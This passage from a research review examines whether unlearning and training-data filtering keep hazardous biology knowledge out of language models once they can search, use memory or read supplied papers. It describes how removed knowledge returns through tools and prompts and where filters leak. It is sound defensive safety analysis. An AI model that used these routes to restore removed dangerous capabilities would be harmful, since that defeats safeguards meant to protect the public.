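| People, Qwen-3-4B, direct preference optimization | 57.7 | 51.1 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 1.14 |
| Books, Qwen-3-4B, negative preference optimization | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 0.48 |
| Books, Qwen-2.5-7B, negative preference optimization | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 0.26 |

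All the unlearned models scored much higher with tools than without them, which Chen and colleagues describe as a failure of unlearning. That description is fair for copyright, where the developer doesn't want the text to appear at all. But it is an incomplete measure of lost protection, because the intact models also improved with tools. In four of the six cases, about a quarter to a half of the protection survived. In the other two, tools helped the unlearned model no more than the intact one.

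Gradient ascent, which directly raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten, probably also made the model worse at using what it found about those people. The model's general ability to use tools seems unharmed, since with tools it scored 64.4 on related facts it was not meant to forget, compared with 63.8 for the intact model.

The ratios above 1 are based on closed-book differences of only 12 and 7 points, so they could easily be lower in another run. Facts about celebrities and *Harry Potter* are also among the easiest to find, so removing knowledge of an obscure laboratory method might preserve more protection.

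Chen and colleagues then trained the models further, penalizing them for searching for or revealing the forgotten facts. This lowered the score on people from 68.6 to 47.5 for the model trained with negative preference optimization and given tools, and it mostly preserved ordinary tool use. They warn that the effect may not carry over to tools or documents that differ from those in training. For protocols, a model would also have to distinguish a forbidden search from a legitimate one on a closely related method.

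### Using a passage after unlearning

Unlearning can also make a model worse at using text it is given. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on two small models that had learned facts about invented authors. After unlearning, the models received each question with a passage containing the answer.

All six methods lowered the scores, by 15.5% to 100% on Gemma-2B-IT. RMU, which disturbs the model's activations somewhat as circuit breaking does, reduced scores almost to zero on both models. In one example, the model with RMU repeated a meaningless syllable. UNDIAL, which trains the model toward different answers instead of penalising the original ones, preserved much more of the ability to use the passage.

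Peng and colleagues regard this loss as a defect, because they aim to remove copyrighted or personal text that a user may still legitimately supply. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for answering as before when it is given the passage. With this term, RMU's scores rose from below 0.05 out of 1 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, while what the models could recall unaided changed little.

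A developer can therefore choose, to some extent, whether unlearning should block the use of supplied text. Blocking that use seems safer for dangerous knowledge, but it also prevents the model from helping a vaccine researcher who supplies a legitimate paper. A model that produces nonsense whenever a topic comes up also makes the safeguard obvious to users, who may switch to another model.

Removed knowledge can return through an agent's memory as well as its tools. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent may keep notes, summaries and downloaded documents in persistent memory. A protocol agent that saves records of earlier experiments could still have a removed method in those files. The paper's benchmark is meant to test all these routes, but according to a caption, the memory and tool stores never contained the forgotten facts, so the results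 so far can't show how much an agent would recover from those stores.

### Larger models and newer filters

OpenAI has published one comparison that involves a larger model and protocol tasks, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on general tests and on biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

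This is weak evidence against filtering. Halving a dataset leaves most facts in it, especially those that many documents repeat, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant documents. Gpt-oss and o4-mini also differ in other ways. Even a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained not to refuse, and to browse more effectively, was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Without a similar version trained on unfiltered data, we can't tell whether filtering contributed to this.

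More thorough filtering of training data seems to work better in larger models, at least when they answer without looking anything up. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. At the largest size, this was like cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for deleting whole documents. The model filtered by words and phrases scored about the same as chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

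Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The likely reason is that a small model learns mostly general language from any text, so removing a topic from its training data has little effect on its performance. A larger model also learns the details of the topic, which are missing from a filtered model's training data.

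These studies show that filtering can produce a large closed-book difference, but they don't test whether any of it remains when the model has tools. The share that remains, S = 1 − r, depends on how often search finds the missing answer (r), not on the size of the closed-book difference. If search finds the answer 90% of the time, 10% of the difference remains, whether the filter lowers the closed-book score by 60 points or by 20. That leaves a difference of 6 points in the first case and 2 in the second.

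Mistakes in the filter also matter. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data by topic, filtered models learned the topics meant to be removed about as well as an unfiltered model given 85% of the usual training. *DETER* (2026) also notes that material the filter misses stays in the training data. That study used medical knowledge and models with at most about 1 billion parameters, and the models needed little further training in absolute terms to relearn the removed material.

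No published study seems to have compared an intact and a filtered model on protocol planning with live search. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could try, but they would first have to train those models to follow instructions and use tools. Researchers could run a harmless version of the experiment by removing knowledge of PCR from a modern model and testing it on unpublished PCR protocols. Besides the four scores needed to calculate S, the test should include a run in which the model is given the source document. If the filtered model does well with the document but badly with search, the protection comes from the model's failure to find the source, and a better search tool could erase it.

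### The UnUnlearning argument

A year before *Deep Ignorance*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model cannot be enough, because a capable model can learn from its prompt, so a user can put the removed knowledge back whenever they need it.

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It has forgotten the word "tiger" but still knows what cats and stripes are, because it needs these concepts to discuss pets and zebras. If a user tells it that a tiger is a big striped cat, it can then reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove knowledge of cats and stripes too, which would damage many harmless uses. Laboratory work has the same problem because routine and dangerous projects share many basic methods.

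At best, unlearning leaves a model as if it had never been trained on the knowledge, and such a model can still learn it from a prompt. For example, a model that has never seen the word "tiger" can learn what it means from a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

*Deep Ignorance* supports the central claim, since its filtered models answered well once they had the abstract. But the argument is only that a model can use reintroduced knowledge, and someone first has to supply that knowledge. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but teaching a model a complicated laboratory method might take dozens of papers, and a novice would have to choose the right ones. A model with a search tool can do some of this work itself, so the argument is stronger when the search tool is better.

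*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) replies that removal should be one of several layers of defence, so it doesn't have to stop every attack. This is reasonable as long as the layers fail independently. Removal forces the user to reintroduce the knowledge through the prompt, where a filter can catch some attempts. But both layers fail if the user can find the text elsewhere and word it so that the filter misses it.

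O'Brien and colleagues also reply in a footnote that they expect the model to offer limited uplift where a search tool can supply the missing knowledge, since a person could search without the model. This reply has the same weakness as the broader argument that people can search anyway. Filtering leaves the model's general ability to explain and adapt a document mostly intact, and that ability may be what a novice needs.

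Circuit breaking addresses the gap more directly because it can stop a model from using reintroduced text. It did so in the test with abstracts, although it was less durable than filtering.

The argument also counts less against removal in open-weight models. Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering prompts and answers, but a developer can't force someone to run a filter on their own computer. The realistic alternatives to removal are releasing the model with the knowledge or not releasing it. Incomplete removal may still be better than none, provided the developer doesn't treat a low closed-book score as proof that the model is safe.

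### Where removal still helps

Removal should help most when the model would have learned something in training that a user's tools can't easily find. For example, a developer may train on private or licensed data, or on pages that have since disappeared from the web. A model can also pick up practical knowledge, such as the usual reasons a method fails, from passing remarks in thousands of papers. A search for this knowledge may fail even though each remark is public, because no single page contains all of it. If knowledge is completely unpublished and nobody has put it in the training data, a filter has nothing to remove.

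Removal can also help against an offline user, who has to know in advance which documents to save. If their collection answers 30% of their questions, r is 0.3 and about 70% of the protection remains under the simple formula. The filter would hinder a knowledgeable user with a large library much less. They could also go online for the missing papers, so removal mainly slows them down.

The tools themselves may restore a removed capability. A harness can connect a language model to a biological model that works on DNA or protein sequences, and filtering the language model's training text does not change that second model. Some developers filter the data for biological models too. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The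 Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* treats it as an open question whether the filtering results from language models apply to models like these.

Removing knowledge helps less where good sources are easy to find and general skill is enough to use them. A filtered model with search can find an enzyme's settings in a manual nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering biology text also leaves general programming skill intact, so a model with a suitable sequence program may still do the precise work of designing DNA fragments. For such tasks, filtering mainly removes the model's ability to work from memory, which few users need.

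### Controlled retrieval for trusted users

Unlike open-weight developers, a provider that runs the model on its own servers can control what the model retrieves for each user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and giving it access to databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is serving trusted users.

As a harmless example, suppose a company keeps its unpublished PCR methods out of a model's training data. An outside customer who asks about one of them gets a general answer. When an employee asks, the harness searches the company's collection and adds the right method to the prompt. The provider can record each retrieval, correct a document without retraining the model, and withdraw access if an account is used suspiciously.

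Trusted users can supply the filtered text themselves only if the model can use knowledge it never learned, and that ability also weakens filtering as a safeguard. Circuit breaking on the same topics would make the model fail even when a trusted user supplied the text. A provider could keep one version with circuit breaking for the public and another without it for approved users, but it would have to run both.

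Retrieval may not meet all of trusted users' needs, because a database can supply a written method but not the practical knowledge a model absorbs from thousands of papers. Roland and colleagues propose keeping that knowledge in a removable part of the model. During training, text on a sensitive topic always updates a small separate module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The provider can then switch the module on for trusted users and off for others. The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model had about as little knowledge of that topic as a model trained on data with the topic filtered out.

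With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model, whereas ordinary filtering needs a separate run for each. When only half the data had labels, the modules kept the topics apart better than filtering did. However, the team judged the models by their loss on text and did not test whether a model with a module switched off could still plan a protocol with search. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a sensitive skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

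Controlling retrieval only works if the provider controls every source. If an untrusted user's model can search the open web, the provider protects only information that isn't on the web. If the model can't search the web, the user can find a paper and paste it into the chat, so the provider would have to check prompts too, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend. Blocking web search also makes the product less useful for ordinary science. A provider could limit the block to sensitive topics, but a request for a harmless step in a dangerous project may look exactly like a request for routine work.
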